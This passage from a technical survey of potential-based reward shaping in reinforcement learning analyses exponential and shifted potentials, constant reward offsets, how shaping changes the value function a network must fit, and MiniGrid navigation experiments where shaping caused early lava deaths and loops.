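Multiplying the potential by a constant does not help, because the required rise is proportional to Φ(s) and so scales by the same factor as the actual rise. A potential that grows by a constant factor from one state to the next solves the problem if the factor is large enough. Grześ analysed potentials of the form κᵈ, where d is the distance to the goal and κ is at most 1. Moving one step closer multiplies the potential by 1/κ, so the shaping reward has the right sign at every distance as long as κ is no greater than γ.

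Müller and Kudenko generalise this by replacing Φ(s) with c^Φ(s), where the base c is greater than 1. If Φ rises by δ, the shaping reward is

γc^(Φ(s) + δ) − c^Φ(s) = (γc^δ − 1) × c^Φ(s).

The agent earns a positive shaping reward whenever c^δ is greater than 1/γ, whatever the potential of the current state. Moves that lower the potential or leave it unchanged always earn a negative shaping reward.

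In a 25×25 grid with γ = 0.95, if the potential Φ rises evenly from 0 in the starting corner to 1 beside the goal, each good step raises it by about 0.02. The plain potential rewards these steps positively only while Φ is below about 0.4, so the shaping reward has the wrong sign for more than half of the way. With c = 32, the base in Müller and Kudenko's experiments, any step that raises Φ by more than 0.015 gets a positive reward, which includes every good step. With c = 2, the required rise is 0.074, so no good step gets a positive reward.

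No base works for every rise in potential, however small, so a continuous potential will always give some moves the wrong sign. The remedy also assumes that r equals (1 − γ)Q₀. Otherwise, the required rise again depends on the current potential, although Müller and Kudenko note that it grows only logarithmically with the potential.

### Shifting the potential

A designer can correct a mismatch between r and (1 − γ)Q₀ without touching the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. On a step between two such states, this changes the shaping reward by

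γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b.

If the shift b equals (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, the three conditions depend only on the sign of the original F, not on r or Q₀. For example, if each step gives a reward of −1 and the table starts at zero, b is 1 and cancels that reward. By Wiewiora's equivalence, an agent with this shift learns like an unshaped agent whose table starts at Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), whatever Q₀ was. The term r/(1 − γ) is the return from taking ordinary steps forever.

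Grześ's corridor experiments in effect tested such a shift, because the positive and negative potentials differed only by a constant. With γ = 1, a constant cancels out of the shaping reward, and Grześ found exactly the same performance with both potentials.

The shift causes a problem when an episode ends. A terminal state must keep a potential of zero, so the last step has no γb/(γ − 1) term to offset the constant subtracted for the state before it. Its reward changes by b/(1 − γ) instead of b. With γ = 0.95 and b = 1, each ordinary step gains 1 and the last step gains 20. The ranking of policies doesn't change, but early in training an agent receives a large reward for ending the episode anywhere, including in a bad terminal state.

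The terminal update needs its own threshold because a terminal state has a value of zero. The update's target is therefore just the reward, and the estimate rises only if the reward exceeds Q₀. Müller and Kudenko use (1 − γ)Q₀ here too, which would be right only if terminal states also started at Q₀. With the correct threshold, the part of the shift that compensates for Q₀ cancels out and does no harm at terminal states. But the part that compensates for r adds −r/(1 − γ) to the reward for ending an episode, which can cause problems when r is a step cost.

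Terminal states also limit the values the potential can take. Before any shift, stepping into the goal earns the goal reward minus Φ(s), and stepping into any other terminal state earns r − Φ(s). For the agent to repeat only the step into the goal, Φ(s) must lie between r − Q₀ and the goal reward minus Q₀. If the goal reward is 1 and r is 0, the potentials of all states from which an episode can end must lie within a range of width 1. Müller and Kudenko's threshold gives the same width. These bounds also mean that if the goal reward is no larger than the reward for any other step, no potential can make the agent prefer the goal to other terminal states on the first update.

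### Constant rewards as optimism or pessimism

Sun and colleagues treat adding a constant to every reward as a change in starting estimates, and they use it to control exploration. In a task that never ends, a constant b shifts every optimal Q-value by b/(1 − γ), while a new network's outputs still start near zero. A negative constant therefore makes the agent optimistic, because untried actions look better than they are, so the agent tries them. A positive constant makes it pessimistic, and it keeps choosing actions whose estimates have already risen.

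Unlike a constant potential, this method does not correct the reward on the last step. Müller and Kudenko point out that this can change the optimal policy in tasks that end. Suppose γ = 0.95 and the agent is one step from a goal worth 1. Adding 0.1 to every reward makes finishing worth 1.1 and wandering forever worth 0.1/0.05 = 2, so the agent should never finish. A constant potential of −2 would also add 0.1 to each ordinary step, but it would add 2 to the last one, making finishing worth 3, which is 1 more than wandering forever.

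The experiments mostly show the predicted pattern. Sun and colleagues trained DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on five exploration tasks with sparse rewards and found that subtracting 0.5 from each reward improved learning. They also tested a curiosity bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Early in training every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus acts as a positive constant. DQN learned more slowly with the bonus than without it, but the bonus improved learning when they subtracted 1 or 1.5 from it to make it negative. Constants between −1 and −2.5 worked well, while more negative ones made the agent explore too much for the number of steps it had.

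Pessimism is useful when the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates. In this setting, Sun and colleagues found that adding a positive constant to the reward improved learning and adding a negative one harmed it. A constant of 8 worked well in most tasks, but one task needed only 1 and another did better with 50. They acknowledge having no theory for choosing the constant.

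Müller and Kudenko's formula gives a partial answer. In a simulated humanoid task, good agents earn about 5 per step, so with estimates near zero the matched shift is about −5. Sun and colleagues report that adding −5 raised final performance by about 60%, while adding 5 slowed learning and led to a worse result. In their sparse-reward tasks, the matched shift would be close to zero, yet a negative constant still helped. Those agents had no informative potential to follow, so they gained from trying more alternatives. A matched shift makes sense if the designer trusts the potential, because it lets the agent follow the potential without first testing everything else.

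### Grid experiments

Müller and Kudenko tested the matched shift on a grid with a tabular Q-learner, using γ = 0.95 and three initial Q-values (−1, 0 and 1). The potential was an exponential function of the exact number of steps to the goal. One version of the task gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the other gave −1 for every step. Episodes stopped after 250 steps, and they ran training five times for each setting.

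With the goal reward, the agent converged to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the initial Q-value, in which case it converged very quickly. The required shifts are small (−0.05, 0 and 0.05). By Wiewiora's equivalence, the three matched agents are equivalent, which explains why all three succeeded. A mismatched agent behaves like one whose initial Q-values are wrong by 1 or 2, in a task where no return exceeds 1.

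With the step cost, the matched shifts are 0.95, 1 and 1.05. Again only the matched agents reached the optimal policy, but each of their runs either converged very quickly or did not converge at all. Müller and Kudenko treated the time limit as a terminal state, so the shift added about 20 to the reward on the last step of every episode that ran out of time. Some agents then kept returning to where an earlier episode had stopped. Some mismatched agents began to improve late in training, which Müller and Kudenko attribute to the optimism that constant negative rewards create.

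### Experiments with neural networks

Müller and Kudenko also trained DQN agents with γ = 0.99 on two standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 per step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. The potential increased as the pole got closer to vertical. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect measure of progress because the car must slow down whenever it changes direction.

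In theory, the shift in Mountain Car should be about 1, and this value produced the best policies. The agent also solved the task reliably with a shift of 0, but not with the other values. These results are good evidence for cancelling the step cost.

The Cart Pole results are harder to interpret. The matched shift is about −1. According to the full paper, shifts of zero or below led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping, while agents with positive shifts kept the pole up for almost no time. The conference abstract by Müller and Kudenko reports the opposite signs, with success at zero and above and failure below. The full paper's version fits the theory better, but a shift of zero, which should be a clear mismatch in this task, worked about as well as the negative shifts. Positive shifts may also have failed because the agent learned to drop the pole, since a shift of 1 adds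 100 to the reward for the step on which it falls.

Neither task tests the part of the formula that depends on initial Q-values, because untrained networks gave estimates between about −1 and 1, which would change the matched shift by at most 0.01. Müller and Kudenko did not try to correct for initial Q-values, because a network's estimates for unvisited states can drift. They suggest, based on the Mountain Car results, that estimates drifted little in that task, but they did not measure the drift. Sun and colleagues also assume that estimates far from the training data stay near zero. They call this assumption mild and expect suitably regularised networks to meet it, but Rashid and colleagues' results with small networks give reason to doubt it.

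## How shaping changes the value function a network must fit

Starting estimates matter less as an agent gathers experience, but shaping has a more lasting effect under function approximation because it changes the function the network must fit. A table can store V and V − Φ equally exactly, while a network may fit one much better than the other. A shaped network learns V − Φ, a correction to the potential, so how well it fits depends partly on how complicated that correction is.

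### When the target becomes easier

The ideal potential is V*, because the optimal policy's shaped value is then zero everywhere. In the three-state task, potentials of 9 for Start and 10 for Middle leave Q-values of 0 and −0.9 in Start and 0 and −1.9 in Middle, which are the advantages. In *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) argue that these Q-values are easier to learn, even though the agent does not know in advance which ones are zero, because each action's expected immediate reward now equals its advantage. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake without estimating later rewards. Zou and colleagues approximate V* by learning a potential from related tasks, while Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's own value estimates.

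A rougher potential can still help if the approximator is too coarse for the task. Bertsekas (2019), in *Biased Aggregation, Rollout, and Enhanced Policy Improvement for Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a method that groups states into cells and learns one number per cell. Without shaping, the value estimate is constant within each cell. With shaping, the estimate is Φ plus a constant for each cell, so the potential supplies detail that the cells cannot represent. Bertsekas proves that the error in any state is at most

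ε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the largest difference in V* − Φ between two states in the same cell. Suppose γ = 0.9 and V* varies by up to 3 within a cell. The bound is 30 without shaping, but it falls to 5 if V* − Φ varies by only 0.5. If Φ = V*, ε is zero and the method finds an optimal policy however badly the designer chose the cells.

In the extreme case, a single cell covers the whole task, so an unshaped estimate is the same number everywhere. An agent that uses it to plan one step ahead can compare only immediate rewards. With shaping, if Φ is the value function of some existing policy, the agent instead picks the best first step before following that policy. This is a standard way to improve a policy, and here all the information about later rewards comes from the potential.

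Bertsekas notes that with a linear approximator, the potential Φ serves as an extra feature. Shaping fixes its weight at 1, so if Φ is misleading, the agent can only cancel it with its other features. An agent that received Φ as an ordinary input could learn to give it less weight.

A potential can be far from V* and still be good. For example, V* + 1,000 leaves a target of −1,000 in every state, which a cell can represent exactly. In *SUAF*, Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about advantages. Their method computes an action's effect on the immediate reward exactly and approximates its effect on later rewards with a limited set of features. Shaping leaves the total advantage unchanged but moves some of it between the two parts. If Φ is the value function of the current policy, the immediate part contains the whole advantage, and the approximation error is zero for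 any number of features. A constant potential doesn't change the error, while others can raise or lower it. The potential therefore needs to match the variation in V that the features miss.

### When the target becomes harder

A potential that jumps can make a smooth target discontinuous. Suppose a robot has to pass through three doors, and the potential counts the doors it has passed. The true value rises gradually as the robot approaches each door, but the potential jumps by 1 when the robot goes through. The network's target, V − Φ, therefore rises gradually and then drops at every door. A jump in the potential helps if the value function has the same jump. In a maze, for example, two positions on either side of a wall can have very different values. A potential based on shortest-path distance also jumps at the wall and can remove most of this difference from the target, but one based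 on straight-line distance leaves it in place.

The scale of the potential causes a different problem. Shaping never changes the advantages, so a large potential makes the target larger without increasing the differences between actions. If the best action beats the next one by 0.1 and V − Φ spans a range of 500, an error of 0.1% of that range, or 0.5, in one action's estimate is enough to reverse the choice.

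The potential may also depend on information that the network does not receive, as in the navigation tasks with a limited view. Suppose V − Φ is 2 in one position and 6 in another that looks identical and is equally common. The critic's best estimate under squared error is then 4, which is wrong by 2 in both positions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the potential also helps by supplying information about position that the critic lacks. They name poor fit as one possible cause of the loops that trapped some of their agents, but they did not test this.

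### How a shared cell can reverse the choice

A poor fit matters most when it changes which action looks best. For example, a task might have two states and two actions, either of which ends the episode. Action a earns 1 and action b earns 0 in both states. The approximator puts both states in one cell, so it learns a single average for each action. 90% of the data on a comes from state 1, and 90% of the data on b comes from state 2.

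Without shaping, the averages are 1 and 0, and the agent correctly chooses a. Now let Φ be 5 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Every action leads to a terminal state, so the shaping reward is −Φ(s), which subtracts 5 from both rewards in state 1. The averages become

- for a, 0.9 × (1 − 5) + 0.1 × 1 = −3.5
- for b, 0.1 × (0 − 5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5

and the agent chooses b. Action a is still better by 1 in each state, but its average includes far more of the state with the large deduction. Statisticians know this reversal as Simpson's paradox. In this example, it occurs whenever the potential of state 1 exceeds that of state 2 by more than 1.25, because the 90/10 split carries 80% of the difference into the comparison.

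Shaping can also correct such an error. Suppose the shaped values are instead those of the original task, so that a earns −4 and b earns −5 in state 1, while a earns 1 and b earns 0 in state 2. An unshaped agent with the same data wrongly chooses b. Using the optimal values, V* = −4 in state 1 and V* = 1 in state 2, as the potential changes the values to 0 for a and −1 for b in both states. The averages are then 0 and −1 however the data are split between the states, so the agent chooses a.

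| Task and potential | a, state 1 | a, state 2 | b, state 1 | b, state 2 | Average for a | Average for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task, no shaping | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First task, Φ = 5 and 0 | −4 | 1 | −5 | 0 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Second task, no shaping | −4 | 1 | −5 | 0 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Second task, Φ = V* | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

More data with the same split would not help, because the averages would stay the same. The shaping theorem still holds, since a remains the optimal action in every row. Bertsekas writes more generally that shaping preserves the optimal policies but "may change significantly the suboptimal policies" that approximate methods produce.

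### When the fitted potential cancels

The reversal depends on having unequal amounts of data from the two states. With equal amounts, the shaped averages in the first task would be −1.5 for a and −2.5 for b, and the agent would choose correctly. In each state, the estimates for both actions would be wrong by the same amount, 2.5, so their order would not change.

This holds for any linear fit under three conditions: every action uses the same features, every action gives the states the same weights, and the training targets are full returns. Let x(s) be the feature list of state s, and let μ(s) be its weight in the data. For each action a, the agent chooses weights w_a to minimise

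Σ μ(s) [Q(s, a) − w_a · x(s)]²,

where the sum is over states. If the features are not redundant, the solution is

w_a = M⁻¹ Σ μ(s) x(s) Q(s, a), where M = Σ μ(s) x(s) x(s)ᵀ.

Under shaping, Q(s, a) − Φ(s) replaces Q(s, a). The solution is linear in the targets, so the new weights are

w'_a = w_a − u, where u = M⁻¹ Σ μ(s) x(s) Φ(s).

The list u contains the weights of the best linear fit to the potential. Neither M nor u depends on the action, so shaping lowers every action's estimate in state s by the same amount, u · x(s). The differences between the actions' estimates don't change, so the greedy choice doesn't either. This holds however jagged or large the potential is, even if it makes the value estimates very inaccurate.

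### What breaks the cancellation

If the data weight the states differently for each action, each action also has its own fitted potential u_a. Shaping then changes the difference between the fitted values of actions a and b by (u_b − u_a) · x(s). This change comes only from the part of the potential Φ that the features cannot represent, because the part they can represent is fitted exactly under every weighting.

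An agent that follows one fixed policy and sees only the cell takes each action with the same probability in both states, so it cannot produce unequal data within the cell. A learning agent can, because its policy changes. Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.2 first prefers a and always arrives in state 1, then prefers b and always arrives in state 2. It takes its preferred action 90% of the time, so if the two periods are equally long, their combined data has exactly the split in the example. Many algorithms combine data this way. For instance, *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) analyses an agent that refits its Q-function before every episode to all the data collected so far.

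**Bootstrapping.** Let Φ̂(s) be the fitted potential u · x(s), and suppose that shaping has so far lowered every estimate by exactly Φ̂. The next target for a Q-learner is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q̂(s', b) − Φ̂(s')],

where Q̂ is the unshaped estimate and the maximum is over actions b. Rearranging gives

r + γ max Q̂(s', b) − Φ(s) + γ[Φ(s') − Φ̂(s')].

The last term is the error of the fitted potential at the next state. The next state depends on the action, so this error does not cancel.

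To see the effect, add an earlier state to the first task, with its own cell and a potential of 0. Going left earns 0 and leads to state 1, while going right earns 1 and leads to state 2. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 0.9 for left and 1.9 for right. Even if the data in the shared cell is split equally, its best shaped estimate is −1.5, so the targets are

- for left, 0 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1.5) = 3.15
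- for right, 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 × (−1.5) = −0.35

and the agent goes left. It earns a shaping reward of 4.5 for entering state 1 and should expect to lose 5 on the next step, but the shared estimate includes an average loss of only 2.5. An agent that learned from full returns would see the whole loss and go right.

Taking the maximum does no harm in this first round, because Φ̂(s') is the same for every action. But once the errors differ between actions, the maximum tends to select an action whose estimate is too high, and the update passes that error back to earlier states.

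**Nonlinear networks.** The proof relies on the fit to Q − Φ being the fit to Q minus the fit to Φ, which is not true of a nonlinear network. For example, a very small network whose output is a line with at most one bend can fit a value function that bends at position 3 or a potential that bends at position 7, but their difference has two bends. The network has to miss at least one of them, and which one it misses can differ between actions.

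Shaping can also break the assumptions behind theoretical guarantees. Dann and colleagues assume that the network, or other class of functions, can represent Q* exactly, and that it can represent the exact target computed from any estimate in the class. Shaping changes the optimal value function to Q* − Φ, which a class containing Q* may not contain. Both assumptions still hold if adding or subtracting Φ never takes a function out of the class, as with linear functions whose features include Φ. A network of fixed size generally isn't guaranteed to have this property.

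### What researchers have measured

There is little direct evidence about how shaping affects the fit of a value function. Most experiments with shaping report rewards or success rates, which also depend on exploration and initial value estimates. The clearest comparison of fitted value functions comes from a small planning problem, and the clearest measurements of value error are for constant potentials.

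The planning problem appears in *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (2025). A searcher has to decide whether to keep looking for treasure at a site that may be empty, and the state is the probability that the treasure is there. The method computes values at a few evenly spaced probabilities and interpolates between them. The paper uses a solution of the same problem on a coarser grid as the potential. With five points, the shaped method came close to the optimal value function, and it was more accurate than the unshaped method with both five and six points. This is expected from Bertsekas's bound, and the paper proves a version of that bound for interpolation. The comparison somewhat favors shaping, though, because the coarse solution bends at different places from the new grid, and adding it to the new interpolation gives a more flexible curve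 than five points alone.

Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, measured value error directly. They subtract the average reward r̄ from every reward in tasks that never end. This is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of r̄/(1 − γ), because γΦ − Φ is then −r̄. In a three-state example with an average reward of 1, it changes the values as follows:

| Discount factor | Original values | Centred values |
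|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

In each row, the states' values differ by at most about 2, but at γ = 0.99 an uncentred learner has to learn these differences on top of an offset of 100. Naik and colleagues argue that errors in estimating the offset can easily hide the differences between actions.

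They tested this on a task with seven states and an average reward of 0.25, using 50 runs of 50,000 steps. With the exact average subtracted, the value error started much lower than the uncentred learner's, which was about r̄/(1 − γ), or 25 at γ = 0.99. The uncentred learner eventually reached the same accuracy but took much longer, even with the step size that suited it best. Estimating the average during training also reduced the error quickly, but left it slightly higher at the end. These learners used tables, so by the same algebra as Wiewiora's equivalence, an uncentred table that started at 25 would have had the same errors as the exactly centred one. The experiment therefore measures how much starting far from the target slows learning, and doesn't test what an approximator can represent.

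Experiments with deep networks give similar but less direct evidence. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested five common algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games without ordinary episodes. All five performed poorly when every reward included a large common offset. Centring rewards made the algorithms insensitive to the offset, improved performance in many tasks and maintained it in the rest. Performance with centring still fell as γ approached 1, though much less sharply. These gains in reward are consistent with a large offset making values harder to learn, but they don't show whether the difficulty comes from poor fit or poor starting estimates.

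Shaping with potentials that vary between states has helped in some settings and harmed in others. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Machines*, studied tasks with several stages, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it. They computed a potential for each stage from a reward machine, which is a small diagram of the stages. In grid worlds, with values stored in tables, shaping helped ordinary Q-learning and a variant that learns about every stage from each step, but it harmed a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each move between stages. They also tested a continuous world where the agent had to touch moving balls in a given order, using Q-networks with three layers of 1,024 units. When one agent had to learn ten such tasks, shaping lowered the performance of every method. They conclude that shaping helped in discrete domains but not in continuous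 ones.

The potentials suggest that the networks' poor results come more from their starting estimates than from difficulty fitting the shaped values. In the coffee task, the shaped agent earns 0.09 per step for staying in the first stage and 0.1 for staying in the second. With γ = 0.9, these rewards imply potentials of −0.9 and −1, the negatives of the values that the algorithm computes for the two stages. Shaping therefore adds nearly the same constant to the target everywhere, which should not make its shape much harder to fit. But it changes the effect of the starting estimates. The tables started at 2, so by Wiewiora's equivalence the shaped learner behaved like an unshaped one that started at 1.1 in the first stage and 1 in the second. The highest possible return is 1, so these starts were still optimistic but much closer to the true values. A network usually starts near zero, which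 would correspond to an unshaped start of about −0.9 or −1, so pessimistic that the agent has little reason to try anything new.

Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test this explanation. They report that shaping could slightly help the hierarchical method with certain initial Q-values and stage rewards, so the starting estimates mattered in at least those cases. An experiment to isolate the effect of fit would have to train the shaped and unshaped networks on the same fixed data, match their starting estimates, and compare their errors against known values of V − Φ and V, respectively.

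## Slower learning, deaths and loops in navigation experiments

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained a deep reinforcement learning agent on two small navigation tasks, varying only the reward between conditions. A good potential sped up learning in one task, but a valid potential slowed it in the other, where several shaped runs never learned.

### The tasks and the potentials

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a room seven cells wide and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A line of obstacles with one opening crosses the room, and the map changes every episode. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal after t steps earns 1 − 0.9t/324, so reaching it in 20 steps earns 0.94. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Crossing*,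 describes the wall version as much easier.

The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It sees only a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 cells (the large and small views) and has no memory.

The straight-line potential is −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is that distance at the start. The shortest-path potential is −b/B, where b is the number of moves in the shortest path to the goal around the walls or lava, and B is that number at the start. Both potentials are −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The training program computes them from the full map, which the agent never sees.

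Because the opening always lies between the two corners, the shortest route takes 12 moves on every map and never leads away from the goal. The straight-line potential therefore rises throughout this route. It misleads only an agent that has walked past the opening and needs to turn back.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents using PPO with standard hyperparameters. They did 10 runs per condition, 160 in total, each lasting 3 million steps. Every 20,000 steps they tested the agent on 20 separate maps, without shaping. Their main measure is the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training. It is close to 1 for an agent that learns quickly and reliably. They registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests before starting the runs.

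### Faster past lava, slower past walls

The table gives the mean area for each condition and, in brackets, how many of the 10 runs never learned, meaning that their final success rate was below 10%.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line | Shortest-path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, large view | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, small view | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
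| SimpleCrossing, large view | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, small view | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential gave a larger area than no shaping, by 0.27 with the large view and 0.35 with the small one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the first difference was barely significant (p = 0.0499) and the second was clearly significant (p = 0.007). The shortest-path potential also beat the straight-line potential, by 0.39 with the large view and 0.34 with the small one. The straight-line potential did not differ detectably from no shaping.

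The shortest-path potential seems to have helped by leading agents to the opening in the lava. With the large view, 61% of the unshaped agents' episodes in the first 50,000 steps ended in lava. After about 100,000 steps, most of their failures were timeouts, and in 88% of those timeouts the agent had not crossed the lava line. It had learned to avoid the lava but hadn't found the opening. At the end of training, 6% of episodes with the shortest-path potential timed out before the agent crossed the line, compared with 23% with the straight-line potential.

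SimpleCrossing left little room for improvement, since the unshaped agents already scored about 0.9. With the small view, the straight-line potential lowered the area by 0.12, from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002). Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave this result out of their abstract, but it is their clearest evidence that potential-based shaping can slow learning. If success had jumped straight from 0 to 100%, these areas would put the jump at 180,000 steps without shaping and 540,000 with it. The two groups finished with similar success rates, 96% and 93%, so the lower area mostly reflects slower learning.

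The shortest-path potential lowered the mean area in the same setting by 0.29, more than twice as much, but the difference is not significant (p = 0.22) because its runs split into two groups. Three scored zero, and the other seven must have averaged about 0.93, which is as good as no shaping. The straight-line potential, by contrast, slowed learning without stopping it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also registered a test of whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less. They found no detectable effect, but the test was unlikely to settle the question. It counts only the steps between crossing the line and reaching the goal in successful episodes, so it leaves out the search for the opening and any run that never succeeds. The intervals are also wide. The one for the straight-line potential on LavaCrossing runs from 17.7 steps in favour of the prediction to 6.6 steps against it.

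The findings on deaths and loops that follow are exploratory, meaning that the registered tests did not cover them.

### Why shaping increased early deaths

Lava cells are terminal states, so their potential has to be zero. But both potentials are negative everywhere else, which makes zero the highest value on the map. An agent that steps from s into lava receives

F = γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s),

which is positive. Halfway to the goal on the straight-line measure, this is a reward of 0.5, while the best possible step forward earns about 0.12.

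Toro Icarte and colleagues had noticed the same side effect in *Reward Machines*. In their coffee task, breaking a decoration ends the episode in failure, but shaping gives the agent a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for doing it.

Lava is still never the better choice overall, because an episode that ends there has the same discounted shaping total, 1, as an episode that reaches the goal. But PPO updates the policy using advantage estimates rather than whole returns. With λ = 0.95 and a critic that still outputs zero, the formula for an unshifted critic adds the full 0.5 to the advantage estimate of a step into lava. It adds only about 0.08 for surviving at the same distance from the goal, because the negative potentials of later states cancel most of the 0.5. The gap closes as the critic learns to subtract Φ, so the extra deaths should occur mainly at the beginning of training.

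That is when they occurred. The next table shows the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| View | No shaping | Shortest-path | Straight-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.225 | 0.289 | 0.533 |
| Small | 0.187 | 0.430 | 0.582 |

The terminal reward cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not account for the difference between the two potentials. Suppose lava fills row 4 except for an opening in column 2, the goal is in column 7 of row 7, and the agent stands in column 6 of row 3. It is 4.1 cells from the goal in a straight line but 13 moves away on foot. Its shaping rewards are:

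| Action | Straight-line | Shortest-path |
|---|---|---|
| Step into the lava | 0.49 | 1.08 |
| Step towards the opening | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| Step away from the opening | 0.02 | −0.07 |

The shortest-path potential gives more than twice as much reward for dying here, yet agents trained with it died less often. The other two rows suggest a reason, though nobody has tested it. The straight-line potential penalises the walk back to the opening, so it tends to keep the agent beside the lava, where a single forward step ends the episode. The shortest-path potential draws the agent away towards a cell where going forward is safe.

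Khabibullaev and Dandekar also lowered the straight-line potential by 0.118 in every cell next to lava, to warn the agent. The change made no difference to the area under the success curve, and the early death rate was 0.563, slightly higher than without the warning. The warning failed because the shaping reward for stepping into lava is −Φ(s), which rises by 0.118 when Φ(s) falls by 0.118. A designer can't use the potential to punish the fatal step itself, because the potential of the lava has to stay at zero. The warning also penalises the approach to the opening, which has lava on either side.

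Raising the potential from −b/B to 1 − b/B would be a more promising remedy, because stepping into lava from halfway would then give a shaping reward of −0.5 instead of +0.5. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this potential, but only on SimpleCrossing, which has no lava.

### The reward for staying far away

They had a different problem in mind for that test. For a step between two non-terminal states, the shaping reward splits into two parts:

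F = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s').

The first part measures progress, and the second depends only on where the agent ends up. Since γ − 1 is −0.01 here, the second part is positive whenever the potential is negative. With the shortest-path potential, it equals 0.01 × b/B. An agent that turns on the spot or bumps into a wall next to the start therefore collects about 0.01 per step, more than it would for doing the same near the goal.

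These shaping rewards are harmless when discounted. An agent that waits at the start forever gets a shaping total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as an agent that walks to the goal, which also gets the task's own reward. Without discounting, an agent that waits at the start for 324 steps collects 3.24 from the second part of F, while one that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 0.1.

The three failed shortest-path runs on SimpleCrossing fit this pattern. Nearly all their training episodes timed out, and when the trained agent always took its most likely action, it looped in every test episode. An agent without memory can't escape such a loop because it does the same thing each time it returns to the same position. The raw total was 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that timed out, but only 2.11 to 2.14 in the rare successes. If the agent spent a whole episode in one area, the timeout totals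 imply that it was 8 to 10 moves from the goal.

This doesn't prove that the shaping rewards caused the loops. PPO discounts rewards, and the discounted return is about 1.78 for a 20-step success and slightly less than 1 for a timeout. For the shaping rewards to have caused the loops, short-term estimates would have had to mislead the agent, as with the lava.

### What the shifted potential tested

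Adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state reverses the sign of the second part of F, so standing still is penalized by up to 0.01 per step. Müller and Kudenko had worked out the theory of such shifts, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar applied one to the shortest-path potential on SimpleCrossing with the small view. With the same ten random seeds as before, two runs still never learned. Loops were about as common as with the original potential (47% of test episodes compared with 41%), and the mean area was 0.61, well below the 0.94 of the unshaped agents. Khabibullaev and Dandekar conclude that the per-step bonus alone does not explain the loops and that the cause remains unknown.

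The shift had a serious side effect, though, which makes the test hard to interpret. The cell before the goal now has a potential of 11/12, and the agent loses all of it on the last step:

| Potential | Task reward after 20 steps | Shaping on the last step | Total for the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −b/B | 0.94 | 0.08 | 1.03 |
| 1 − b/B | 0.94 | −0.92 | 0.03 |

The total for entering the goal is negative if the agent needs more than 30 steps, and early successes rarely take so few. Khabibullaev and Dandekar expect the shift to weaken the goal signal, and they report that half the shifted runs were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes after 500,000 steps. The eight runs that did learn must have averaged about 0.76, so the shift slowed learning in those runs too.

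The experiment therefore removed one possible cause of failure and introduced another. Runs can fail without a reward for standing still, but that reward may have contributed to the original three failures. Two of those three seeds learned after the shift, while one seed that had learned before it now failed.

The number of failures is also small. If shaping had no effect and three of the 20 runs in the unshaped and shortest-path groups failed, all three would be in the shortest-path group by chance about one time in ten.

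Besides a critic that fits V − Φ poorly, Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest reward normalisation as a possible cause of the loops. They did not test this, but the software's details make it plausible. The library divides each reward by the running standard deviation of the discounted returns and caps the result at 10, as Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* shows. An unshaped agent that has never reached the goal has seen only returns of zero. When it first succeeds, the standard deviation is still tiny, so the goal reward is scaled to 10 or close to it. A shaped agent receives rewards of various sizes before it reaches the goal. If it had spent its early episodes waiting at the start, the standard deviation would be about 0.26, and a goal reward of 0.9 would be scaled to about 3.5.

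So the unshaped agents may have received a much stronger signal from their first successes, which would make shaping look worse than it would without normalisation. Normalisation can't be the only factor, because the LavaCrossing experiments used the same normalisation and the shortest-path potential helped there.

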